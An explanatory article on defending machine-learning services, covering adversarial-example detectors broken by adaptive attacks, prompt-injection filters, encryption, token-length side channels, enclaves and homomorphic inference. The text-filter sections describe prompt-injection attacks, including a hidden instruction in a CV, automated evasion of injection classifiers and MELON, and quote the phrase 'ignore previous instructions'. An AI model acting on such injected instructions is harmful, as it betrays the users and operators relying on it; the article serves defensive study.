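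Some detectors seemed effective because their developers tested them on weak attacks. One, a network that examined the classifier's inner layers, detected 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade it, the network caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean pictures. Another detector worked on images of digits but failed on colour photographs, because it relied on typical attacks slightly changing the digit images' borders, which are almost always black. A third measured how typical the classifier's internal values for a picture were for its label. On colour photographs, the adversarial version looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

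Carlini and Wagner had the most trouble with a detector that ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much the answers varied. It still detected 60% of the examples from their first adaptive attack, and they would have reported a fairly strong defence if they had stopped there. They rewrote the attack, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to colour photographs had to be about five times as large as without the defence, but they remained invisible.

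In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted. Many defences only hid the gradient that attackers follow. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens: a defence may contain a step with no useful gradient, add randomness that makes the gradient noisy, or chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Rounding colour values is an example of the first, because a tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded result unchanged. Inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can look for them by estimating the gradient in some other way.

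Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, even though the developers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against every defence. The team concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated, because each defence requires an attack designed for it.

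Theory also gives a reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for one budget can be used to build a robust classifier for half that budget. If a model and its detector are reliable up to a budget of 8, any picture within 8 of a clean one either gets the right label or raises an alarm. When an attacker has changed a picture by at most 4, the defender can search all the pictures within 4 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the model's label for that picture. The search always succeeds because the clean original is among the candidates. Any picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 away from the original, so its label is correct.

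This search involves too many pictures to run in practice, but it provides a way to check published claims. Tramèr used it to check the claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results would have implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built, so the tests were probably too weak.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that detectors have improved but still miss about half of the attacks aimed at them, and sometimes nearly all. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the original classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns from adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. The system rejects a picture if the classifier labels it harmless but the verifier gives that label a low probability.

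The tests of the verifier used three sets of small images, an attack budget of 8 out of 255 and false-alarm rates slightly above 5%. Among altered pictures that had already fooled the classifier, between 51% and 57% also got past the verifier. The older confidence, energy and Mahalanobis scores did far worse, letting through between 97% and 100% of the pictures when the attack targeted them directly. The attack usually made altered pictures look less suspicious than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the best-known set, the altered picture had the more suspicious energy score in only about 2% of random pairs of one altered and one clean picture.

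The verifier was trained on attacks that limited the largest change to any colour value, and it did not reliably stop attacks that instead limited the Euclidean norm of the change. On two of the three image sets, one such attack got past it about 95% of the time. The verifier also labelled 86% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93% for the classifier.

Other groups report more encouraging results in easier tests. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on one attack and found that it still worked well on four others without retraining. This is useful against attackers who use standard tools, but it doesn't show that the detector would withstand an attack designed to evade it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* claims a theoretical guarantee that adversarial changes leave detectable inconsistencies. By Tramèr's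 argument, a guarantee covering every attack within a budget would be a remarkable result, so the proof's assumptions are worth checking to see which attacks they include. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whole batches of queries instead of single inputs, though a harmless change in what customers upload can also trigger the alarm.

Zhang and colleagues argue that current models which handle both images and text are still vulnerable to the same basic transfer attacks as a decade ago, and they do not expect this to change soon. Their results on commercial systems support the claim about current models, and the record since 2017 makes their forecast plausible.

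### Filters for text

An attacker only needs words that a language model will act on, and ordinary language offers many ways to make the same request. The attacker does not have to hide changes to the input from people.

The simplest text filter is a blocklist of forbidden phrases. A rule that rejects every email containing "ignore previous instructions" stops people who copied that phrase from a website, but it also rejects a newsletter that warns readers about it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C advises developers to be wary of blocklists because an attacker can rephrase the request in endless ways.

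Patterns match more inputs than single phrases do. A pattern that accepts any of ten verbs, followed by any of ten adjectives and any of ten nouns, matches 1,000 phrases. It still misses the same request in French, or a polite sentence that uses none of the listed words. Patterns are more reliable for text with a fixed form, such as card numbers and API keys.

Unicode normalisation removes some disguises before the filter runs. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several ways to write what looks like the same text. For example, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent, and Latin letters also have full-width versions for use in East Asian text. Normalisation converts such variants into a standard form, so one blocklist entry matches them all. The common forms of normalisation do not turn a Cyrillic а into the Latin a it resembles, and they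 leave some invisible characters in place, so the operator needs additional rules for these.

Rules that remove invisible characters or normalise text can damage legitimate input. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word, and one widely used form of normalisation turns x² into x2. The service should also pass the model the same text that it checked. If it normalises a copy for the filter but gives the model the original, the model receives text that the filter never checked. Normalisation only undoes tricks with characters, so a plainly worded malicious request comes out unchanged.

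Classifier-based filters are designed to detect the intent behind the words. They are usually small language models that developers train on harmless prompts and known attacks. The filter scores each new text, and the service blocks any text that scores too high. This can catch paraphrases that no pattern covers, but the filter has learned from examples, and an attacker can search for its mistakes.

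Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested four such filters: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Their automated attack used a language model to propose variants of an injection, kept those that did best and repeated the process. After each attempt, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and in more than 90% against the other three. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters.

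Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions. An emailed instruction to delete a temporary file may be legitimate, and a filter that checks only the email cannot determine whether the user wants the file deleted. A stricter threshold would block more of these attacks, but also a lot of ordinary business correspondence. When attacks are rare, most of the blocked messages would be harmless, as in the example of the pictures.

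These success rates probably overstate the danger from a stranger who sends one email and never learns how the filter scored it. The researchers gave the attack feedback and a large amount of computation because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. But only Model Armor is proprietary among the four filters, so a patient attacker could practise against the others on his own computer. The researchers also warn against comparing the rates of different defences, since the tests varied.

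Another kind of detector checks what the model does with a text. MELON runs the assistant twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the same documents. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, an instruction in one of the documents probably caused it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed MELON in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence, and in 95% when the attack took it into account. The detector relies on an injected instruction having the same effect in both runs, so an attacker who knows this can write an instruction whose effect differs between them.

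### Why a prompt is not a database query

Web developers faced a similar-looking problem with SQL injection, where careless code pastes a visitor's text into a database query. The remedy is a parameterised query, such as

```
SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE sender = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command before it uses the value for the question mark, so no value can change that structure, and nobody has to maintain a list of dangerous inputs. If someone enters a database command instead of a name, the database searches for messages from a sender with that name and finds none.

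SQL has a grammar with fixed places for commands and for values. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from the whole prompt. He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to assess job applications. If an applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, the model may act on it, even though the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

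Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. David C says such techniques can make attacks harder, but he regards them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not make. Unlike the database, which follows a rule, the model has learned a tendency to treat marked text as data.

Nasr and colleagues tested several defences that try to create this separation. StruQ, the closest to a parameterised query, trains a model to expect instructions and data in separate parts of a structured prompt. In every case they tried, their attack made the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task, often by making the data look like instructions from the system. Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from the rest. In tests on simulated office assistants,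 the attack success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed set of known attacks but rose above 95% with adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges for them, and thinks a model will always be open to this. His judgement is about how current models work, so it may not hold for a different design. For now, he advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can do when one does. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right.

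### What filters and robust training can add

The crude attempts against the phishing-page detector and ID.me suggest that most attackers are not researchers with unlimited computation. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A filter that blocks well-known phrases forces attackers to write their own and risk discovery while testing them. Some will give up, but an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to spend a few days on the work.

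Adding more filters helps less than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues combined several and still bypassed them. Each filter also adds false alarms. If two filters each wrongly flag 1% of clean inputs and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag almost 2%.

Operators can also pair input checks with adversarial training, which changes the model itself. For each training picture, the algorithm first looks for the worst change within the budget and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error on the altered picture. In symbols, it looks for the parameters w that minimise the average of

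max L(f_w(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e,

where L measures the error, y is the correct label and e is the budget. The attack has to run again throughout training, because the model's weak points move as its parameters change. If each attack takes seven steps, training needs roughly eight times as much computation.

Nasr and colleagues consider this the only form of training on attacks that has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it uses. Training on a fixed collection of attacks, as Meta SecAlign's developers did, has repeatedly failed. Adversarial training can also help a detector greatly. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed it from their verifier's training, the share of attacks that got past the verifier rose from 54% to almost 100%. A developer who wants a guarantee rather than a test result can use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy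 copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This gives a provable margin of safety around each picture but reduces accuracy somewhat.

The rules from the previous section are still useful alongside such a model, but they cannot limit how much an attacker changes a picture, because the service does not have the original to compare. If a model has learned to withstand changes of up to 8, an attacker can use 16, though a careful viewer might notice.

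Zhang and colleagues mention a hypothetical check that could supply the missing comparison. A camera could cryptographically sign every photograph, and the service could then verify that nobody had altered the picture since. Unlike a range check, this would distinguish a value of 100 from one of 108. A practical version would have to allow for websites' routine cropping and resizing, and someone could still use a signing camera to photograph an altered picture on a screen. The service would also have to decide how to handle unaltered photographs that carry no signature.

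## What does encrypting a request protect, and from whom?

Encryption hides a request from everyone who lacks the key, so its protection ends wherever someone decrypts the request. With ordinary transport encryption, the gateway decrypts it. A trusted execution environment decrypts the request inside a hardware-isolated part of a processor, which is designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on the data without decrypting it, and only the client can read the result. These methods reduce the number of people a client has to trust, but none of them prevents a hostile client from encrypting and sending a harmful input.

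### From the client to the gateway

Most services encrypt traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure websites. The client and the gateway first agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms. The gateway presents a certificate, which lets the client check that it has reached the real service. The two sides then establish a shared secret key and use it to encrypt the rest of the connection.

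Secrecy alone does not prevent changes. In a stream cipher, the sender combines each bit of the data with a bit of a secret keystream. The result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, and the recipient repeats the operation to recover the data. Suppose that a picture contains the colour value 100:

```
colour value 100          01100100
keystream                 10110011
ciphertext                11010111
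attacker flips one bit    11011111
decrypted value, 108      01101100
```

The attacker has raised the value by 8 without knowing the key. If he already knew the picture, he could change all its values this way and turn it into an adversarial example before it reaches the model. Modern TLS prevents this with an authentication tag, a short code that the sender computes from the ciphertext and the secret key. Nobody can compute a valid tag for altered data without the key, so the gateway checks the tag and closes the connection if it is wrong.

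TLS stops an attacker on the network from reading or altering requests, but the attacker can still delay or block them. Once the gateway decrypts a request, the gateway's software, the model server and some of the operator's staff may have access to it, and it may appear in logs. An operator can protect the data on the internal network by opening a second TLS connection from the gateway to the model server, but the machines at both ends still handle the data unencrypted.

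Data can also leak at the client's end. Many chatbot websites run scripts from analytics and advertising companies in the user's browser, where the conversation is readable. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined 42 chatbot platforms, including some for health, legal and educational questions. Of these, 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which lets a tracker link a conversation to a person. TLS does not prevent this, because the tracker is the intended recipient and can decrypt the data.

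### Signing the request itself

The tag in TLS covers a single connection, so it offers no protection once the gateway has forwarded the request. The client can instead sign the content of the request with a private key, and the model server can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone who controls the gateway changes a colour value from 100 to 108, the check fails. The signed content should include the time and a unique number, or an attacker could record a valid request and resend it. The server also has to check the signature before it resizes the picture.

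A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact content, but it doesn't show the holder's intentions. A paying customer can alter a picture before signing it, and an email with a genuine signature can still contain a prompt injection.

Whether encryption helps against manipulated inputs depends on when the attacker changes them. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) lists data encryption and sophisticated preprocessing as countermeasures against the manipulation of inference data. In the paper's experiments, the attacker could change images right after the camera had taken them. Adversarial changes made a traffic-sign classifier mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit sign.

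If the camera encrypted each image and added an authentication tag, that attacker could no longer alter an image unnoticed, so the recommendation is sound for the case the survey tested. These measures do not help if he puts stickers on the stop sign, because the camera then encrypts a picture of an altered sign, or if a customer prepares an adversarial example on his own computer. The survey's entry is too broad, since it covers all manipulation of inference data. Khalid and colleagues add that battery-powered devices may lack the energy for encryption.

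### What packet sizes and timing reveal

TLS hides what a message contains but not how long it is or when it arrives. The length of the encrypted data follows a simple rule,

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where C is a small constant. For most traffic this reveals little, but chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model has generated it. An observer can then see the length of every token.

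Cloudflare, which hosts AI models, gives an example in *AIサービスでトークン長のサイドチャネル攻撃を軽減する* (2024). Someone asked a model about Portugal, and the first two packets of the answer had lengths of 95 and 93. Each packet included 91 characters of wrapping, so the first token had four characters and the second had two. These two tokens were the beginning of the word "Portugal".

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reconstructed the answers of AI assistants from such sequences of lengths by training language models to guess which sentences fit them. According to Cloudflare, the attack reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55% under ideal conditions. Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the sample results, but the accuracy varied widely when they tried other prompts and models. An attacker also can't tell a correct reconstruction from a plausible wrong one. Cloudflare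 fixed the problem by adding a field of random length to every message, so that a packet's length no longer revealed the length of its token.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise a conversation's topic without reconstructing its words. They wrote 100 questions about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, together with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets, then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions. The attack worked even on some services that sent several tokens at once.

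Each classifier's score is its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of target conversations found). Guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Sizes were usually more informative than timing. With one Mistral model, for example, the classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone.

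Real surveillance is harder because the target topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. That precision is uncertain because the test may have been too small to measure it. The projected values are consistent with a test on roughly 2,300 unrelated questions, where a single false alarm would be a rate of more than four in 10,000. At that rate, if the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations in the projected network, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

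McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading these projections conservatively and note that network noise may weaken the attack. But an internet provider can observe the same customer many times, and the classifiers kept improving with more data. Someone a government already watches is probably at risk of having the topics of their conversations revealed, even if mass surveillance would produce many false alarms.

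They told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while others declined or did not reply. Paganini, in *AI chat privacy at risk*, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft added random text to each streamed message, as Cloudflare had done, and that Mistral used a similar method. McDonald and Bar Or tested three possible defences on GPT-4o mini:

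| Defence | Classifier's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding, Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time, OpenAI's service | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets, OpenAI's service | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These small improvements are close to a worst case, because the defences helped GPT-4o mini less than they helped most models. Sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for the majority of the models in that test. Adding fake packets keeps the answer flowing smoothly but doubles or triples the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably makes the known attacks impractical, though better attacks could change that. Paganini also passes on advice for users, such as choosing a model that does not stream its answers, so that an observer sees the total length of the answer but not the lengths of its parts.

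*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack meant to get around the defences. It examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one. Most companies that build on somebody else's model cannot add padding, because it requires changes to the streaming interface. In the attack, the eavesdropper records the traffic from his own conversations with the same application, then searches these recordings for traffic that resembles the victim's. A language model uses the matching conversations as examples and writes an answer that fits the lengths observed in the victim's traffic, and another model repeatedly revises its guess at the user's question.

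On medical and legal applications, NetEcho recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original. This standard is lenient for such applications because many of their conversations resemble each other. A reconstruction that reads like a typical conversation about the right illness might score well even if it gets the patient's details wrong.

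Encrypted traffic can reveal more than the topic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. A classifier used the size and timing of the traffic to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy and the kind of prompt, such as coding or summarising, with 76.7% accuracy. Guessing among the six kinds of prompt would have been right 17% of the time. When several agents worked together, the classifier identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, and it still recognised tasks from a single agent's traffic.

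The test conditions favoured the eavesdropper. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, where no other customers' requests disturbed the timing, and used only 60 different prompts. The classifier chose from a fixed list of possible answers. Accuracy would probably be lower on a busy commercial service. Even so, knowing which model a service runs helps an attacker prepare a transfer attack.

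### Decrypting inside protected hardware

Suppose a company sells a model that diagnoses diseases from X-rays and runs it on a rented cloud server. The company does not want the cloud provider to copy the model's parameters, and the hospitals do not want the provider to see their patients' images. TLS cannot protect the parameters or the images from the provider if the provider controls the machine that decrypts them. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) describes a solution that uses Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment. SGX creates isolated areas called enclaves, which even the server's operating system cannot read directly.

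The company and the hospitals need evidence that they are talking to a real enclave with the right program in it. They get it through remote attestation, which works roughly like this:

1. The company uploads the program that runs the model, without the parameters. The processor loads the program into an enclave and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code.
2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to the hardware. The company verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of its own program.
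3. The company and the enclave agree on a shared key. The signed statement also has to cover the enclave's part of this exchange, or the cloud provider could forward a genuine statement and substitute a key of its own.
4. The company encrypts the parameters with the shared key and sends them to the enclave.
5. Each hospital checks the enclave in the same way and agrees on its own key with it. The hospital sends an encrypted X-ray, and the enclave decrypts it, runs the model and returns an encrypted diagnosis.

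The provider carries the data back and forth but never holds the keys. Attestation does not show that the program is free of bugs. If its image parser has a flaw, the processor will still sign the hash of the flawed code. Grover and colleagues therefore included only the files each model needed, which made the trusted code about a third smaller.

Apple uses a related design in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts a request for particular servers only if they attest that they run software Apple has listed in a public log. Outside researchers can inspect the listed software. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Each company designs the hardware and runs the service, so users still have to trust that company's hardware.

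### How an enclave can leak

An enclave hides the contents of its memory, but the operating system may still see which parts of the memory it uses. Grover and colleagues showed that this can reveal information about a picture being processed by a neural network. Many neural networks contain ReLU functions, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The software in their study wrote a new value to memory only when a number was not positive, so the pattern of writes depended on the picture.

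To exploit this, an attacker who controls the operating system first runs his own pictures through the model and records the memory patterns. He trains a simple classifier to predict the model's label from the pattern. When a victim sends an encrypted picture, the attacker gives its memory pattern to the classifier. The classifier predicted the label correctly for 97% of handwritten digits and 71% of small colour photographs. The models were 99% and 79% accurate, so the attacker lost little by not seeing the pictures.

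The attack predicts only the input's label, though some descriptions treat these figures as rates for recovering the input itself. For the hospital, the leak is still serious because the label is the patient's diagnosis. Grover and colleagues removed it by replacing the conditional writes with instructions that access the same memory whatever the number is. Across 11 networks, the protected version took about 17% longer to run on average. It does not hide its running time, which may also depend on the input.

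Their design also assumes that nobody has extracted the processor's secret keys. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix challenged that assumption with an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By comparing ciphertexts, the researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, which let them make a program running outside an enclave appear to be running inside one. They also undermined attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors.

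Some attacks on enclaves require physical access to the server, and chip makers generally don't promise to prevent them. Enclaves therefore protect a client better against a hacker who breaks into the cloud provider's software than against the provider itself, whose staff can open the server whenever they like.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the server's hardware with the input. The Paillier scheme, for example, lets a server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by numbers it knows. These two operations are enough to compute a dot product, the weighted sum that makes up most of a neural network's computation.

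In a toy version, everyone knows the number 15, and only the client is supposed to know its factors, 3 and 5. To encrypt a number m from 0 to 14, the client picks a random number r that shares no factor with 15 and computes

(1 + 15m) × r^15,

keeping only the remainder after division by 225. Suppose that the client's inputs are 2 and 1. With the random numbers 2 and 7, they become 158 and 88. The server's model has the weights 3 and 4.

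Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the hidden numbers, and raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies its hidden number. The server therefore computes

158³ × 88⁴,

which leaves a remainder of 182, and sends this to the client. The client raises 182 to the fourth power and gets a remainder of 151. It subtracts 1, divides by 15 to get 10, and multiplies by 4 to get 40. The remainder of 40 after division by 15 is 10, which is the right answer:

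3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10.

The exponent 4 and the final multiplication by 4 both come from the secret factors. The server never had access to the 2, the 1 or the 10. Real keys have hundreds of digits because a number as small as 15 is easy to factor.

Systems for neural networks commonly use newer schemes that pack many numbers into one ciphertext (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022, *SIMC 2.0*). One operation then acts on all the numbers at once. In the example above, the server could multiply the packed inputs (2, 1) by the weights (3, 4) to get (6, 4). To add the 6 and the 4, it has to rotate the packed numbers to (4, 6) and add the two versions, which gives (10, 10). Rotations take much longer than additions or multiplications, and much of the research on faster protocols aims to use fewer of them.

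### Why nonlinear layers cost so much

A neural network also needs nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which are much harder to carry out on encrypted data. Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, and no polynomial exactly matches ReLU, which is zero for negative numbers and rises steadily for positive ones. A developer can replace ReLU with a polynomial approximation, but a closer approximation takes more multiplications in a row, and each one adds noise to the ciphertext. With too much noise, the client can no longer decrypt the result, so the server has to use larger ciphertexts or refresh them partway through.

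Many systems instead combine homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation, in which the client and the server compute a result together without showing each other their data. They use secret sharing, which splits each value into two numbers that look random on their own. For example, they can split −3 into 12 for the client and −15 for the server. To add two shared values, each side adds its own shares. Working on the shares separately does not work for ReLU. ReLU of −3 is 0, but applying ReLU to each share gives 12 and 0, which add up to 12.

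The two sides therefore use a garbled circuit. One side translates the function into a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts it, and the other evaluates it without learning the values inside. A garbled circuit works on single bits, so even one ReLU takes many gates and a lot of data. A modern network contains thousands of ReLUs. Xu and colleagues report that nonlinear layers account for almost 99% of the communication in MUSE, one of these protocols. Without encryption, linear layers account for nearly 95% of a network's work.

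Transformers are harder still, because their nonlinear steps include exponentials, divisions and square roots, and a language model repeats them for every token. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes almost 17 hours. An ordinary service that generates 50 tokens a second is 15,000 times as fast. Researchers have published faster protocols since, but this gap explains why early applications concentrated on small classifiers and why services for large language models turned to protected hardware.

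### A correct calculation with a wrong answer

Encrypted computation preserves the model's mistakes. Let Enc and Dec stand for encryption and decryption, and let Eval be the server's calculation on the encrypted input. If the protocol works as it should, then

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x + d))) = f(x + d).

The right-hand side is the model's ordinary output for the altered picture, so encrypting the request does not correct a wrong f(x + d).

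The toy model shows this too. Suppose it labels an input harmless if the score is at least 12 and violent otherwise. The original inputs, 2 and 1, score 10, so the label is violent. An attacker changes the 2 to a 3 before encrypting it. One possible ciphertext for 3 is 179. The server computes 179³ × 88⁴ and gets a remainder of 29, which the client decrypts to 13, so the label is now harmless. The server calculated correctly, but it could not have checked the input against any rule because it never saw the unencrypted values.

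In practice, encrypted-inference protocols change the model slightly when they round numbers or replace ReLU with a polynomial. A few adversarial examples close to the decision boundary may stop working, and a few clean pictures may get different labels. An attacker can allow for this by preparing the adversarial picture on a copy of the model with the same approximations. Key-based defences, by contrast, deliberately change what the model computes by training it on scrambled inputs and scrambling the inputs it receives.

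Homomorphic encryption makes tampering easier if a service uses it alone. Encrypting a number requires only the public key, so someone who intercepts the client's 158 can multiply it by 88, an encryption of 1. The remainder, 179, is an encryption of 3 instead of the original 2. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor the original number. The client should therefore send homomorphic ciphertexts over TLS, whose authentication tag reveals the change.

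### A client that breaks the rules

Many protocols for secure inference assume that both sides are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. In *MUSE*, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2021) argue that this is reasonable for a server with a reputation to lose, but not for thousands of clients who may be anonymous. The paper shows that a dishonest client could use such a protocol to steal the model.

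Suppose again that a value inside the network is −3, which the client and server hold as 12 and −15. If the client reports its share honestly, ReLU turns the −3 into 0. A dishonest client can claim that its share is 112, which makes the hidden value 112 − 15 = 97. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the client and server receive new shares that add up to 97. The client then subtracts 100 from its new share, which returns the hidden value to −3, as if the network had no ReLU at that point.

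ReLUs make a network's parameters hard to work out from its outputs, because without them the network is a system of linear equations. In their conference talk, Srinivasan and colleagues report that the attack needs between 24 and 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack that used only the model's outputs. It also recovers the parameters exactly, while the earlier attack only approximated them. They tested it on networks 100 times deeper than those in the earlier work, with 60 times as many parameters. Xu and colleagues also describe the attack as needing far fewer queries than the best black-box extraction.

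Encryption made the model easier to steal here because the client took part in every layer of the calculation, instead of only sending a picture and receiving a label. The problem affected more than one protocol. *SEEK* (2022) presents another extraction attack in which a client secretly shifts values inside the network and watches how the final output changes.

Srinivasan and colleagues designed the MUSE protocol to stop such clients. It attaches an authentication code, similar to the tag in TLS, to the client's shares. If a client claims to hold 112 instead of 12, the code no longer matches and the server detects the change. According to the talk, on one image classifier MUSE took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi, a protocol that assumes honest clients, and required about 20 times as much communication in the preparatory phase. A general-purpose protocol with similar protection was about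 21 times slower than MUSE in that phase.

Xu and colleagues report less favourable figures for MUSE, with both computation and communication at least 15 times those of Delphi. The two accounts roughly agree on communication but not on computation, possibly because they count different things. A later protocol, SIMC, cut communication for functions such as ReLU about 30-fold, and SIMC 2.0 ran 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast as SIMC.

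These protocols assume that the server runs the right model. A dishonest operator could save money by running a cheaper one, or return a random label, and the client could not detect this from the encrypted exchange. The protocols also do not prevent ordinary model extraction, because even a client who follows MUSE exactly learns the model's answers to their queries.

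## Does scrambling inputs with a secret key make a model harder to fool?

Scrambling inputs with a secret key mainly helps against attackers who cannot get answers from the protected model. In a key-based defence, the developer scrambles every training picture, and the service scrambles every request with the same key. Unlike ordinary encryption, the scrambling stays in place when the model runs, so it changes what the model learns. Developers hope that an attacker without the key cannot compute the gradients needed to fool the model.

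### A secret in front of the model

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, argued that most defences fail because the defender knows nothing that the attacker cannot also find out. Cryptographers solved a similar problem long ago with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Taran and colleagues therefore placed a secret transformation P in front of the classifier f, so that the service computes

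f(P(x, k))

for a picture x and a key k. The attacker may know the design and the training data, and he may see the label for any picture he sends. He does not know the key and cannot see the output of P.

The transformation must not depend on the training data, or the attacker could learn it from the same data. Each classifier should also have its own key. If every self-driving car had its own key, for example, the manufacturer would have to train a separate model for each car.

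Taran and colleagues used the simplest transformation they could, randomly reordering all the pixels in a picture. They tested it on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes, against two gradient-based attacks. The method works badly on more complicated pictures because it scatters neighbouring pixels, and image classifiers rely on patterns among them. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) found in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* that this reordering reduced accuracy to 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 labels.

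### Three ways to scramble a block

AprilPyone and Kiya kept more of the picture's structure by scrambling it only within small blocks:

1. Divide the picture into square blocks, for example of 4 by 4 pixels.
2. Write the colour values of each block as a list.
3. Scramble every list in the same way, as determined by the key.
4. Turn the lists back into blocks and leave each block where it was in the picture.

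A block of 4 by 4 pixels with three colour values each has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 values. A CIFAR-10 picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 64 such blocks.

The first way to scramble a list is pixel shuffling, which puts the values in a different order. The first value can go to any of 48 places, the second to any of the remaining 47, and so on. The number of possible orders is

48! = 48 × 47 × … × 1 ≈ 1.24 × 10^61.

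The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 203, so specifying one order takes about 203 bits. Many ordinary encryption systems use 128-bit keys. However, 203 bits is an upper limit, because the key is a starting number for a random-number generator. With a 64-bit starting number, the generator can produce at most 2^64 orders.

Bit flipping leaves the values in place and inverts half of them. The key selects 24 of the 48 positions, and each value there is subtracted from 255, so 100 becomes 155. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) calls this the negative/positive transformation, because it works like a photographic negative. The number of ways to select the positions is

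48! / (24! × 24!) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13,

or about 45 bits. A computer that tested a million selections a second would need about a year to try them all.

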